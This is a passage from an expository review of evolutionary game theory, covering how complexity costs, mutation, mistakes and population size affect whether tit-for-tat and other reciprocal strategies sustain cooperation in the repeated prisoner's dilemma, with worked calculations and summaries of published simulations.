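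Teck-Hua Ho's earlier simulations also suggested that penalizing larger machines reduces cooperation. Van Veelen and García give them little weight because the runs lasted only 100 generations and probably included too few changes of strategy. In the three-strategy example above, a single stay at TFT lasts about two thousand times as long as one of those runs, though mutation in that example is extremely rare.

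In another set of simulations, van Veelen and García fixed the complexity cost k at 0.01 and the continuation probability at 0.85, and varied the population size N from 2 to 1,024. The product kN therefore ranges from 0.02 to about 10, which takes selection on complexity from almost neutral to strong. They conclude that large populations are bad for cooperation. As N grows, the results move towards what the equilibrium analysis suggests, with ALLD as the most durable strategy.

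At δ = 0.85, TFT can displace ALLD directly only if it exceeds about 9 per cent of the population, a threshold that comes mostly from its first-round loss. Under the imitation rule used above, a TFT mutant's chance of displacing ALLD is 1.6 times the neutral value with 10 players and 2.4 times with 100, but less than a hundredth of the neutral value with 1,000. Chance can easily supply the nine or so TFT players needed out of 100, but more than ninety are needed out of 1,000.

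*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* had already shown that, in games without complexity costs, a single reciprocator can be more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors. The figures for 10 and 100 players show that this can still be true with a small complexity cost.

The other way for a population to leave ALLD is through machines that also always defect among defectors, such as suspicious tit-for-tat. For games with an end, van Veelen and García consider this the main route. The population has no barrier to cross at the start, but each such machine has at least one more state than ALLD, so its chance of spreading falls as kN grows. With k = 0.01, suspicious tit-for-tat takes over at 58 per cent of the neutral rate among 100 players and at 0.05 per cent among 1,000.

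Both routes therefore close at a population size between 100 and 1,000. Over the same range, the rate at which ALLC replaces TFT rises from 1.6 to 10 times the neutral rate.

### Why the theory jumps and the population does not

The smooth change in the simulations conflicts with the static theory, in which ALLD's uniform invasion barrier disappears abruptly at k = 0 if the game has an end. Van Veelen and García attribute the conflict to what a uniform barrier leaves out.

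The barrier measures how large a group of mutants must become before selection favours it, but not how strongly selection opposes it below that size. TFT still faces a barrier as k shrinks, because it still takes a first-round loss against ALLD. Suspicious tit-for-tat has no such loss, yet in the static theory its barrier is 100 per cent for any positive k, because its payoff never catches up with ALLD's. In a finite population, its chance of taking over rises gradually towards 1/N as k falls, and the population begins to leave ALLD through suspicious tit-for-tat long before k reaches zero.

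TFT is an equilibrium only when the complexity cost k is zero, but a population spends almost as much time at TFT with a tiny cost as with none. This is because removing the cost only lowers a single ALLC mutant's chance of taking over a TFT population of size N from slightly above 1/N to 1/N.

The jump occurs because the population is made infinite before k goes to zero. The product kN is then infinite for every positive cost, so even the smallest disadvantage is decisive. If N is fixed, kN goes to zero with k. A cost of one in a million per state is negligible in a population of 1,000 but decisive in a population of 100 million.

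### Where the two static tests fit

The product kN also determines which of the two tests for tie-breaking costs is the better guide. In the endless game, a TFT mutant's advantage over defectors depends on whether its occasional meeting with another TFT player is worth more than the cost of the second state.

A single mutant makes up 1/N of the population. Meeting its own kind is worth b − c, so its expected gain is (b − c)/N, while its additional state costs k. The gain exceeds the cost if kN is below b − c, which is 2 with the standard payoffs. The mutant's payoff against its own kind then matters more, as in Binmore and Samuelson's test. If kN is well above 2, the cost of the additional state matters more, as in Volij's test. This is only a rule of thumb, since chance can also carry a mutant past a barrier of several individuals.

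When the cost k is high enough, the simulations match Volij's test well. ALLD is the only strategy that passes the test, and the simulated populations defect nearly all the time. As k goes to zero, average cooperation in the endless game settles below 100 per cent, although Binmore and Samuelson's test suggests full cooperation, since every strategy that passes it eventually cooperates in every round.

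Van Veelen and García attribute the shortfall to machines with unused states, which neither test allows. One such machine alternates between cooperating and defecting, and defects forever if its partner breaks the pattern. Two copies playing each other average a payoff of 1 per round, half what full cooperation would earn, and never use the permanently defecting state.

Binmore and Samuelson's proof relies on a mutant that makes an unusual move to recognise copies of itself and then cooperates with them. After an unusual move, this machine never cooperates again, so the mutant averages at most 0 while the rest of the population averages 1. No mutant can identify its partner without triggering this punishment, so the population stays at half cooperation.

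When the complexity cost k is positive, the half-cooperating machine fails both static tests, because a copy without the punishing state plays identically against it and avoids that cost. But when k is tiny, the copy is almost neutral and takes over with a probability close to 1/N. The half-cooperating machine then lasts about as long as TFT does before ALLC displaces it.

A fall in k therefore makes the half-cooperating machine with the permanent punishment last longer, but makes half-cooperating machines with no unused states easier to displace. One of these is the four-state machine that defects three times and then alternates between cooperating and defecting. A mutant can use an unusual opening against it without lasting harm, and needs a share of only k of the population to spread. A single mutant is enough in a population of fewer than 100 when k = 0.01, and in one of fewer than 1,000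 when k = 0.001.

Full cooperation does not last either, because indirect invasions end it when the complexity cost k is 0. When k is very small, the population moves among the same strategies at nearly the same rates as at k = 0, so it keeps returning to defection and partial cooperation however small k becomes.

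## Frequent mutation and the cost of tit-for-tat

When mutation is rare, everybody plays the same strategy nearly all the time, so TFT players bear the complexity cost of a second state that they almost never use. When mutation is frequent, some defectors are always present, and TFT players need the second state whenever they meet one. Frequent mutation may be the more realistic case for people. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) cites experiments in which people try new strategies far more often than rare-mutation models assume.

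### The break-even share of defectors

In the endless game, a TFT player earns P per round against ALLD, and an ALLC player earns S. Against everybody else the two earn the same. If defectors have a share x of the population, TFT's memory therefore earns x(P − S) per round and costs k, and it pays for itself when

x > k / (P − S).

The shares of TFT and ALLC do not affect which of the two does better. In the donation game P − S equals c, so with c = 1 and k = 0.01, TFT does better than ALLC as long as more than 1 per cent of the population defects. If the game can end, TFT's first-round loss to a defector matters, and the break-even share rises to k/[δ(P − S)], or 1.1 per cent at δ = 0.9.

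Defectors do badly among TFT players, so selection soon pushes their share below the break-even point. ALLC then gains on TFT until ALLC is common enough for defectors to exploit.

Mutation keeps the number of defectors from falling to zero. Toupo and colleagues use the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so P − S is again 1. Suppose that nearly everybody plays TFT and that 0.6 per cent of their offspring defect. TFT players reproduce at a rate of about 3 and defectors at a rate of 1, so new defectors arrive at a rate of 0.018 and selection removes them at a rate of 2x, where x is their share of the population. The two rates balance when x is 0.9 per cent, which is enough to offset a complexity cost of 0.009.

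At a higher cost, ALLC spreads, but this also helps the defectors, whose share can climb back above the break-even point. The outcome then depends on how the shares of the three strategies rise and fall in response to one another.

### Mistakes also put punishment to use

Players who make mistakes use their punishing states even when everybody has the same strategy. This helps a strategy only if it handles mistakes well, and TFT does not. Even rare mistakes halve what TFT players earn from each other in the infinitely repeated game, so ALLC's advantage among them grows from k to about 1 + k.

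WSLS, which recovers quickly from a mistake and exploits ALLC, does much better. In Imhof and colleagues' 2007 calculations for the endless game, when mistakes are rare, WSLS players average almost 2 against each other, while an ALLC player among them averages only 0.5 and an ALLD player 1.5. WSLS therefore does better than both one-state strategies if k is below 0.5. Without mistakes, any positive k lets ALLC displace it.

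In a game that ends, mistakes must be frequent enough to happen before the last round. At δ = 0.9, with the standard donation game payoffs, a WSLS player earns about 50e more per round than an ALLC player when both play among WSLS players, where e is the small chance that a player makes the wrong move. One mistake in 5,000 moves is therefore enough to offset a complexity cost of k = 0.01.

Mistakes also eliminate some wasteful punishments. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, describes results he proved with Drew Fudenberg, using the example of the half-cooperating strategy that defects forever once anyone breaks its alternating pattern. Mutants cannot displace this strategy when nobody makes mistakes. If players make mistakes, the pattern eventually breaks, and everyone using the strategy then earns nothing.

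A mutant can take advantage of this by behaving like the others until the pattern breaks, then cooperating once as a signal. If its partner also cooperates, the two cooperate from then on. Otherwise, the mutant defects. It does about as well as the others against the alternating strategy and earns nearly 2 against its own kind.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that when mistakes are rare and players care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one, every evolutionarily stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma comes close to full cooperation. They also proved that such strategies exist, and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is one of them for the standard payoffs. Always defect (ALLD) does not count as stable here because the share of mutants it can resist shrinks toward zero as games get longer.

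A complexity cost also threatens the alternating strategy, but it penalises every unused punishment, good or bad. Mistakes make players carry out their punishments, which exposes the bad ones and gives players a reason to keep the good ones.

In finite populations, mistakes reverse the result that favoured TFT. Imhof and colleagues studied large populations with rare mutation and no complexity cost. With ALLD, TFT and ALLC, the population spent nearly all its time at ALLD. With WSLS in place of TFT, WSLS prevailed if b was more than 3c and selection was weak. With all four strategies, WSLS prevailed if b was more than 2c, whatever the strength of selection. With 10,000 players and c = 1, the population spent 92 per cent of its time at ALLD when b was 2, and 97 per cent at WSLS when b was 2.5.

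TFT is almost never common in these results, but it lowers the threshold because it can displace ALLD, and WSLS can then displace TFT. Adding a cost k per state to the payoffs changes the conditions to b > 3c + 4k and b > 2c + 2k. With k = 0.01 and c = 1, the thresholds rise only from 3 to 3.04 and from 2 to 2.02. But the lower threshold depends on TFT displacing ALLD, and the complexity cost also makes that step harder in a large population.

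So mistakes give a strong reason to keep WSLS's second state but not TFT's, which helps only when there are real defectors to punish.

### Without mutation, any cost ends in defection

Toupo and colleagues first examined the three strategies without mutation, in an infinite population and an endless game. When TFT has no complexity cost, ALLD almost always dies out, leaving a mixture of TFT and ALLC. When TFT has any complexity cost, ALLD takes over.

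All three strategies do equally well in one mixture, provided k is below two thirds. Defectors have a share of k, TFT players (2 − k)/4 and ALLC players the rest. With k = 0.1 that is 10 per cent ALLD, 47.5 per cent TFT and 42.5 per cent ALLC. A population at exactly this mixture would stay there, but after a small disturbance it circles around the mixture in swings that are each about 1.8 times as wide as the last.

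The swings widen because defectors become rarer the longer TFT stays common. Meanwhile ALLC slowly gains on TFT. Once ALLC passes about half of the population, defectors begin to multiply, but from so few that ALLC replaces most of the TFT players before defectors become numerous. The resulting outbreak is severe and hits ALLC players hardest, so when TFT recovers, the population is closer to pure TFT than before. Defectors then become rarer still, and the next outbreak is worse. Eventually one outbreak pushes TFT below its invasion barrier against ALLD, which is k/2 with these payoffs, and TFT never recovers.

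A limit cycle is a fixed loop that a population approaches from nearby starting points and then keeps repeating. It cannot occur here, because a general theorem rules it out for the replicator equation with three strategies.

### Adding mutation to the replicator equation

In the replicator equation with mutation, each strategy gains offspring from the others as well as from its own players:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ qⱼᵢ − xᵢ φ.

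qⱼᵢ is the probability that the offspring of a player with strategy j plays strategy i. Without mutation, every offspring copies its parent, and the formula reduces to the ordinary replicator equation. In *Hopf bifurcations and limit cycles in evolutionary network dynamics* (2012), Pais, Caicedo-Núñez and Leonard proved that, under certain conditions, one form of the equation with mutation has limit cycles when there are three or more strategies.

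Toupo and colleagues asked how little mutation is enough to produce a limit cycle among TFT, ALLC and ALLD. They allowed only one kind of mutation at a time, beginning with TFT players whose offspring sometimes play ALLC. This mutation creates lasting cooperation for some costs and mutation rates, even though it looks like the least helpful kind for cooperation, since it removes TFT players and supplies the unconditional cooperators whom defectors exploit.

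The outcomes fall into four regions. For a given low mutation rate, the population passes through them in this order as TFT's cost rises:

| Cost of TFT | What happens |
|---|---|
| Lowest | The population settles at a steady mixture of all three strategies, or at ALLD, depending on where it starts |
| Higher | It cycles forever through all three strategies, or settles at ALLD, depending on where it starts |
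| Higher still | ALLD takes over from almost every starting point, although one unstable mixture of all three remains |
| Highest | ALLD takes over, and no mixture of all three could persist |

Mutation can stop the widening swings because it shortens the periods in which TFT is common. It continually turns some offspring of TFT players into ALLC players, so ALLC recovers sooner and defectors don't have time to become so rare. The defectors then return while there are still enough TFT players to beat them.

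If the cost is low enough, this effect damps the swings completely and the population settles into a steady mixture. Above a certain cost the mixture becomes unstable, but mutation still limits the size of the swings, so the population settles into a repeating loop of fixed size. Just above that cost the loop is a tiny circle around the mixture, and at higher costs it is larger.

The loop disappears at the cost where it touches a tipping point near ALLD. This tipping point corresponds to TFT's invasion barrier. At higher costs, a swing carries the population past the tipping point, and defectors take over. At a still higher cost, the tipping point and the unstable mixture meet and vanish.

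Toupo and colleagues' formulas give the size of these regions. At a mutation rate of 1 per cent, the steady mixture is stable only for costs below about 0.002 and consists of 6 per cent ALLD, 48 per cent TFT and 46 per cent ALLC. The mixture disappears altogether at a cost of 0.54. When the mutation rate exceeds about 14 per cent, so many of TFT's offspring mutate into ALLC that defectors win even if TFT has no complexity cost.

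The share of defectors in the steady mixture is higher than the break-even share, and is about k + 6μ when costs and mutation rates are small. TFT has to earn more than ALLC to replace the offspring it loses to mutation, and it can do so only if there are more defectors to punish.

Toupo and colleagues found similar results when defectors' offspring sometimes play ALLC instead. In one example, with a mutation rate of 8 per cent and a TFT cost of 0.04, the population cycles, and defectors are rare except in brief spikes. This kind of mutation nearly stops when defectors are rare, so it damps the cycles less effectively. When TFT's cost is tiny, a steady mixture requires a mutation rate of about 12 per cent.

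The other four one-way mutations also produce limit cycles, even those that turn cooperators into defectors. In every case the population moves from ALLD towards TFT, then ALLC, then back towards ALLD, the same order as in finite populations with rare mutation. The cycles exist for arbitrarily small costs and mutation rates, but only for certain combinations of the two. Toupo and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for any pattern of mutation among the three strategies, but they have checked only a few patterns and have no proof.

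In both cases described in detail, a state of nearly universal defection remains stable alongside the cycle. One-way mutation can sustain cooperation in a population that already cooperates, but a population of defectors continues to defect.

### When every strategy can turn into every other

A population of defectors can escape universal defection if defectors' offspring sometimes play tit-for-tat. In 2005 Imhof and colleagues let every strategy mutate into each of the others equally often, and found limit cycles in an infinite population for some costs and mutation rates. Toupo and colleagues later mapped the costs and mutation rates that produce these cycles. For some of them, every starting point leads to the cycle, because there is no longer an equilibrium in which nearly everyone defects.

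A rough calculation gives the mutation rate needed to escape from defection. When a share y of the population plays TFT and almost everyone else defects, TFT players earn k − 2y less than defectors. Selection therefore removes them at a rate of y(k − 2y), which peaks at k²/8 when y = k/4. If new TFT players arrive faster than that, their share passes the invasion barrier without help from chance. Half of all mutants from ALLD play TFT, so the mutation rate has to exceed about k²/4, which is one offspring in 400 for k = 0.1 and one in 40,000 for k = 0.01.

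The threshold mutation rate is higher in games that end, because the first-round loss adds to TFT's cost. At δ = 0.9 and k = 0.01, TFT starts out 0.11 behind, and the mutation rate has to exceed about one in 280.

Xu and Wang (2018), in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, added random fluctuations to the same model and calculated which mixtures the population visits most often. With a mutation rate of 1.2 per cent, split equally between the two other strategies, they found:

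| Cost of TFT | Where the population settles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | A steady mixture, mostly TFT and ALLC |
| 0.2 | A cycle |
| 0.24 | A cycle or a state of mostly ALLD |
| 0.35 | A state of mostly ALLD |

At this mutation rate, the rough rule above gives a cost limit of 0.22 for escaping from defection, which fits the change between 0.2 and 0.24.

At a cost of 0.1, the model's equations give a steady mixture of about 11 per cent ALLD, 50 per cent TFT and 39 per cent ALLC. The share of defectors is just above the break-even point of 10 per cent, and players cooperate in about 84 per cent of their moves. TFT can thus remain the most common strategy when its cost is a tenth of what a player loses by cooperating rather than defecting against a defector.

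Xu and Wang found that the population moves slowly through the part of the cycle where TFT and ALLC are common and more quickly through the mixtures with many defectors. In the slow part it cooperates most of the time, even though no mixture is stable.

More mutation does not always help cooperation. Xu and Wang held the cost of tit-for-tat at 0.22 and raised the mutation rate from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent. At the lowest rates the population stays near ALLD. As the rate rises, a cycle appears alongside that state and then replaces it. At the highest rates the cycle shrinks to a steady mixture in which more than 20 per cent of players defect, because mutation supplies defectors faster than selection can remove them.

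Raising the reward for mutual cooperation, R, has a cleaner effect. At a cost of 0.22 and a mutation rate of 1.2 per cent, when R is low the population ends up either cycling or consisting mostly of ALLD. As R rises, the mostly ALLD state disappears, and then a steady, mostly cooperative mixture replaces the cycle.

### Finite populations under weak selection

These models assume an infinite population. *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) derives a formula for large finite populations with any mutation rate, provided that selection is very weak. All strategies are then about equally common on average, and the formula shows which ones are slightly more common.

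It combines two numbers for each strategy. The first, L, measures how well a strategy does in takeovers when only two strategies are present at a time. For each other strategy B, it adds up

Π(A, A) + Π(A, B) − Π(B, A) − Π(B, B),

and divides the sum by the number of strategies. The second, H, is A's average payoff against an equal mix of all strategies, minus the average payoff of everybody in that mix. Strategy A is more common than strategy B if L + NuH is larger for A than for B, where u is the probability that an offspring picks a strategy at random.

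A random pick among three strategies gives the parent's own strategy a third of the time, so the mutation rate μ, which counts only actual changes, is two thirds of u. L determines the outcome when mutation is rare, because the population is nearly always uniform, and H determines it when mutation is frequent, because all strategies are always present.

Antal and colleagues did not include a complexity cost, but one can subtract k from TFT's payoffs. As a worked illustration, take the endless game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Three times TFT's L is 2 − 4k and three times ALLD's is 1 + 2k, so TFT's L is larger by (1 − 6k)/3. TFT's H is smaller than ALLD's by k. TFT is therefore more common than ALLD if

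Nμ < 2(1 − 6k) / (9k).

| Cost of TFT | TFT is more common than ALLD if the number of mutants per generation is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1/6 or more | never |

With 1,000 players and k = 0.05, TFT is more common than ALLD only at mutation rates below about 0.3 per cent.

Frequent mutation thus favours ALLD here, the opposite of its effect in the infinite population. Mutation produces ALLC players as well as defectors, and when selection is too weak to change the strategies' shares much, a third of the population is always ALLC players, whom defectors can exploit. Against an equal mix of the three strategies, ALLD and TFT earn the same before TFT's cost is subtracted, so any cost makes TFT earn less than ALLD.

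Whether TFT is more common than ALLD depends strongly on the game's payoffs. In the endless donation game, for example, TFT's value minus ALLD's is a positive multiple of b − 2c − 3k for both L and H. With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT is therefore more common than ALLD at every mutation rate if k is below one third and at no mutation rate if k is above it. If the benefit is no more than twice the cost of cooperating, TFT is never more common than ALLD.

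The same method also works for games with a fixed number of rounds, m. Without a complexity cost, Antal and colleagues found that TFT is more common than ALLD if b/c is greater than (2m + 1)/(m − 1), when mutation is rare and also when it is frequent. A one-time cost K for TFT changes the condition to

3K < b(m − 1) − c(2m + 1).

For ten rounds with b = 3 and c = 1, K must be below 2, or 0.2 per round.

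Frequent mutation also helps ALLC. Without a complexity cost, ALLC is never more common than average when mutation is rare. When mutation is frequent, it is more common than average if b/c is above (4m − 1)/(m − 1), which is about 4.3 for ten rounds, but it is never more common than TFT.

These comparisons all involve small differences from one third. They rank the strategies but give little indication of how much a population under strong selection would cooperate.

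### Defectors as protection against drift

Tkadlec and colleagues simulated stronger selection without a complexity cost. Each player had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected, and mutants drew both at random. In populations of 100, mutation rates between 1 and 3 per cent produced the most cooperation. At these rates, populations could cooperate at high levels even when the benefit of cooperation was only slightly larger than its cost. When mutation was rare, they cooperated little unless the benefit was at least twice the cost.

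To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues limited players to ALLD, ALLC and a generous version of TFT that always cooperates after the partner cooperates and does so one time in ten after the partner defects. The cost of cooperating was 70 per cent of the benefit. At mutation rates between about 2.5 and 6 per cent, players cooperated roughly 90 per cent of the time. At rates below 0.4 per cent, nearly all players defected.

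Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons why frequent mutation favors generous TFT. First, it keeps introducing generous TFT players into a population of defectors, so their numbers are more likely to pass the invasion barrier. Second, it keeps introducing defectors into a population of generous TFT players, where ALLC would otherwise spread by drift. With a few defectors always present, generous TFT earns strictly more than ALLC. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation remained high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, which confirms that rare mutation is so harmful because of drift to ALLC.

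The same defectors could offset a complexity cost. At a mutation rate of 4 per cent, a third of the mutants adopt ALLD, so about 1.3 per cent of the population become defectors each generation. Under the imitation rule in the simulations, most of them switch back within a generation, and their share settles at about 1.7 per cent. If b = 1 and c = 0.7, generous TFT then earns about 0.011 more than ALLC. A complexity cost of that size, 1.6 per cent of the cost of cooperating, would make their payoffs equal. This is only an estimate for a population made up almost entirely of generous TFT players, but it shows that mutation can outweigh both drift and a small complexity cost.

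Defectors can arise without mutation, through variation in behaviour that players do not pass on. In further simulations, Tkadlec and colleagues found that such variation can also foster cooperation. TFT's memory is worth its complexity cost only if some partners defect, but the reason they defect does not matter.

The results also held for strategies that depend on both players' last moves and for some that look back two rounds, although frequent copying errors by themselves put strategies with longer memories at a disadvantage.

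### Which mutations can happen

All the finite-population models above assume that a mutant is equally likely to take up any other strategy. García and Traulsen (2012) show in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that results depend heavily on this assumption, even when mutations are very rare.

With two strategies, A and B, the ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B is the rate at which B mutates into A times A's chance of taking over, divided by the rate at which A mutates into B times B's chance of taking over. For example, halving the rate at which defectors (ALLD) mutate into TFT players halves the time spent at TFT relative to ALLD. As long as selection has finite strength, sufficiently lopsided mutation can reverse any advantage a strategy has in the game.

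For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, García and Traulsen used the eight deterministic strategies that depend at most on the partner's last move. Three digits give each strategy's opening move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection, with 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. ALLC is 000, TFT is 001, suspicious tit-for-tat is 101 and ALLD is 111.

When every mutation was equally likely, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. When García and Traulsen allowed mutations to change only one digit at a time, TFT was most common over a much narrower range, ALLD overtook it at much weaker selection, and players cooperated less overall.

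The digits help to explain the change. ALLD can no longer mutate directly into TFT, because the two differ in two digits. Defectors must first mutate into suspicious tit-for-tat, which spreads among them only by drift, or into a strategy that cooperates once and then defects, which does worse than ALLD. TFT, by contrast, is one digit away from ALLC, which is one digit away from 010. The strategy 010 cooperates first and then does the opposite of its partner's last move, so it exploits ALLC from the second round onwards.

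García and Traulsen did not include a complexity cost, although six of their eight strategies need two states and the other two, ALLC and ALLD, need one. A cost per state would work in the same direction as the one-digit mutations, because it would hinder suspicious tit-for-tat among defectors and help ALLC among TFT players.

The choice of strategies also introduces a bias. García and Traulsen note that a model with only ALLC, ALLD and TFT favours cooperation from the start. Two of the three strategies always cooperate with their own kind, so a population drifting without selection would spend two thirds of its time at full cooperation. In their set of eight strategies, only ALLC and TFT do so, which reduces the figure to a quarter. Their 2025 paper, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, recommends that modellers choose strategies that are unbiased and computationally equivalent.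 The usual three are biased, and they are not computationally equivalent because TFT needs memory and the other two do not.

Changing one digit at a time is a natural way for strategies to mutate, but not the only one. When García and Traulsen swapped the labels of two strategies, which changed only which strategies each could mutate into, the winner under strong selection was a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates. It won because it did better than every strategy it could mutate into in one step. The economists Bergin and Lipman had argued in 1996 that modellers should specify how mutations arise, because any prediction of a single long-run outcome depends on their assumptions about mutation.

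## Simulations in which memory itself evolves

Van Veelen and García let machines gain and lose states, and reduce a machine's payoff for each state it has. Other researchers have also let memory grow and shrink, mostly without this penalty, and have found that a longer memory can still be a disadvantage. A player who remembers more has more strategies to search through, and each strategy is longer and easier to miscopy.

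### Strategies that can grow

In 1991 the physicist Kristian Lindgren simulated an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players occasionally made mistakes and strategies could become longer. Each strategy was a list of moves, one for each recent history the player could remember. A mutation could change one move, cut the list in half, or double it so that the player remembered one more move. Doubling copied the existing entries, so the longer strategy at first behaved exactly like the shorter one. Because Lindgren also did not penalize length, memory grew through neutral steps, and became useful only when later mutations made the two halves of the list differ.

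The population began with strategies that remembered only the partner's last move. It went through long stable periods broken by sudden replacements of the existing strategies, and ended with strategies that remembered what both players had done in the last two rounds. The successful ones answered a defection with two rounds of mutual defection and then returned to cooperating.

A second round of punishment was worth remembering because of the payoffs Lindgren used, which were Axelrod's: T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) punishes for one round, so a player who always defects against it alternately earns 5 and 1, an average of 3. Two WSLS players earn the same average from each other when neither makes a mistake. With two rounds of punishment, the defector earns 5, 1 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.33.

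In *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games* (2006), Eriksson and Lindgren drew new random payoffs in every round, so neither of the two moves always amounted to cooperation. Each state of a player's automaton set an aim for the round, such as maximising the two players' combined payoff or pursuing the player's own interest. The player then compared the partner's move with the move each aim would have required, and changed state accordingly.

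Each individual mutated about once in 1,000 generations. Mutations added states as often as they removed them, up to a limit of ten states. Adding a state did not immediately change behaviour. Since there was no cost to complexity and no bias towards growth, Eriksson and Lindgren argue that any lasting increase in complexity should reflect a need for it.

The first populations had only one-state strategies, and the self-interested one soon took over. When a strategy appeared that cooperated with its own kind and punished others, both payoffs and the number of states rose quickly. But when players made no mistakes, cooperators that had lost their punishing states gradually became more common. Exploiters then invaded, the simple cooperators died out, and the remaining punishers recovered. The same cycle occurs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in this game players first have to work out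 what counts as cooperating.

A low rate of mistakes stopped the cycle. The strategies that evolved punished a single mistake with a complicated sequence in which both players stopped cooperating. A mutant that went straight back to cooperating after a mistake was punished for it and earned less than the others. One of the evolved strategies had six states, four of which were used only when a partner stopped cooperating. At high rates of mistakes, cooperation did not evolve.

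### Charging for size and charging for activity

In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, Ho (1996) tested two kinds of explicit penalty on automata playing a finitely repeated game. A genetic algorithm produced each new generation by breeding strategies from the more successful old ones. The first generation mostly defected, but without a penalty the population learned to cooperate. A penalty that rose with the size of the machine destroyed this cooperation, while one that rose with how often the machine changed state did not harm it.

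As described earlier, if nobody makes mistakes, always cooperate (ALLC) does better than tit-for-tat (TFT) under a charge on size but ties with it under a charge on switching. After a single mistake, two TFT players retaliate in turn and change state in every round, so a charge on switching would greatly reduce their payoffs.

Van Veelen and García's objection that Ho's runs of 100 generations were too short matters more for one of these results than for the other. At a complexity cost of k = 0.01, selection would raise ALLC's share among TFT players from 1 per cent to only 2.7 per cent in 100 generations. For the share to reach 58 per cent in that time, the level at which defectors can invade when δ = 0.8, k would have to be about 0.05. So if a cost on size ended cooperation within 100 generations, either the cost was fairly large or it stopped reciprocators from becoming common in the first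 place. Van Veelen and García's much longer simulations found an effect in the same direction.

The result for switching is less reliable because ALLC can still replace TFT by drift. A neutral strategy that takes over a population typically needs a number of generations comparable to the population size. A run of 100 generations can show that cooperation gets started under a switching charge, but not that it lasts.

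### A larger set of strategies takes longer to search

*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) matched players with different amounts of memory against each other, with no payoff penalty for remembering more. Memory-one players chose four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Reactive players, who recalled only the partner's last move, chose two. Unconditional players recalled nothing and chose one.

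Two players met in an endless donation game with b = 1. At each step one of them tried out a random new strategy of the kind its memory allowed, and was more likely to keep it if it paid more against the current opponent. Schmid and colleagues averaged the payoffs over a billion steps. With strong selection and c = 0.2, the player named on the left earned:

| | against memory-one | against reactive | against unconditional |
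|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-one | 0.478 | 0.377 | 0.240 |
| Reactive | 0.402 | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| Unconditional | 0.177 | 0.138 | 0.040 |

A pair of memory-one players earns the most, though still well below the 0.8 that full cooperation would give. But when a memory-one player meets a reactive player, the reactive player earns more, 0.402 against 0.377.

Schmid and colleagues then treated memory as a trait that evolves slowly, under the replicator equation, with these averages as the payoffs. Winning the direct contest is not enough for reactive players to take over. At c = 0.2 a reactive player among memory-one players earns 0.402 while the others earn 0.478, so a population of memory-one players is stable. A population of reactive players is stable too, by the narrow margin of 0.382 to 0.377. From the published payoffs one can work out how common memory-one players must be before they gain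 on reactive ones:

| Cost of cooperating, with b = 1 | Share above which memory-one players gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | any share |
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 83% |
| 0.5 or more | never |

At c = 0.5 and above, reactive players do better than memory-one players whatever the mix of the two, and everyone ends up worse off. At c = 0.5 the population earns 0.114, whereas a population of memory-one players would earn 0.135. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma because each player gains by having less memory but the group loses, as with defection in a single prisoner's dilemma.

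The dilemma was more common when selection was weaker. At an intermediate selection strength and c = 0.6, a reactive player among memory-one players earned 0.184, while two memory-one players paired together earned 0.154 each and two reactive players earned 0.140 each. As a result, the population became entirely reactive from any starting mixture. When selection was very weak, unconditional players won.

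Schmid and colleagues trace the handicap to the search for new strategies. When cooperation is hard to sustain, a player needs to quickly find a strategy that defects nearly all the time. If that requires drawing every probability of cooperating below 0.1, an unconditional player succeeds in one try out of 10, a reactive player in one out of 100, and a memory-one player in one out of 10,000. Most random memory-one strategies cooperate about half the time, which their opponents can exploit.

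To check this explanation, they changed how players drew new strategies. In one version every player drew four random numbers, and those with less memory averaged them to get the one or two probabilities they needed. Averages are rarely extreme, so players with less memory lost their advantage, and the dilemma vanished at every cost of cooperating. In another version players with less memory used the most extreme of the numbers, and the dilemma came back. Making everyone's numbers more extreme made little difference. When players kept searching until they found an improvement, the dilemma got worse, because memory-one players tended to find only small improvements. Letting players copy their opponents weakened the dilemma.

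This handicap differs from a complexity cost based on the number of states. Such a cost would treat TFT and WSLS alike because each needs two states, although only TFT is reactive. But the two effects can add up. At c = 0.2, a memory-one player among its own kind is 0.076 ahead of a reactive player, so an additional complexity cost above that amount would let reactive players take over there too.

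The size of the handicap depends on how players look for strategies. In these simulations they draw at random from the whole set. A player that adjusted its current strategy step by step, or learned from others, might find a good one sooner. Schmid and colleagues found that the result extends to longer memories, with memory-one players also doing better than memory-two players at c = 0.5.

### Longer strategies are harder to copy

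A strategy with a longer memory is also a bigger target for mutation. A memory-n strategy needs an entry for every possible outcome of the last n rounds, which makes 4ⁿ entries. As an illustration, and not a result from any simulation, suppose that copying changes each entry with a probability of 0.001:

| Rounds remembered | Entries | Copies without any change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 98.4% |
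| 3 | 64 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 256 | 77% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 36% |

If every copying error ruined the strategy, a memory-five player would need about 2.8 times as many offspring as a rival with perfect copying to maintain its numbers. At a fitness of 2, which two cooperators have in the standard donation game, remembering two rounds instead of one would lower fitness by at most 0.024, similar to the complexity costs in the earlier examples. Remembering five rounds instead of four would lower it by 0.8, more than any benefit of memory in those examples.

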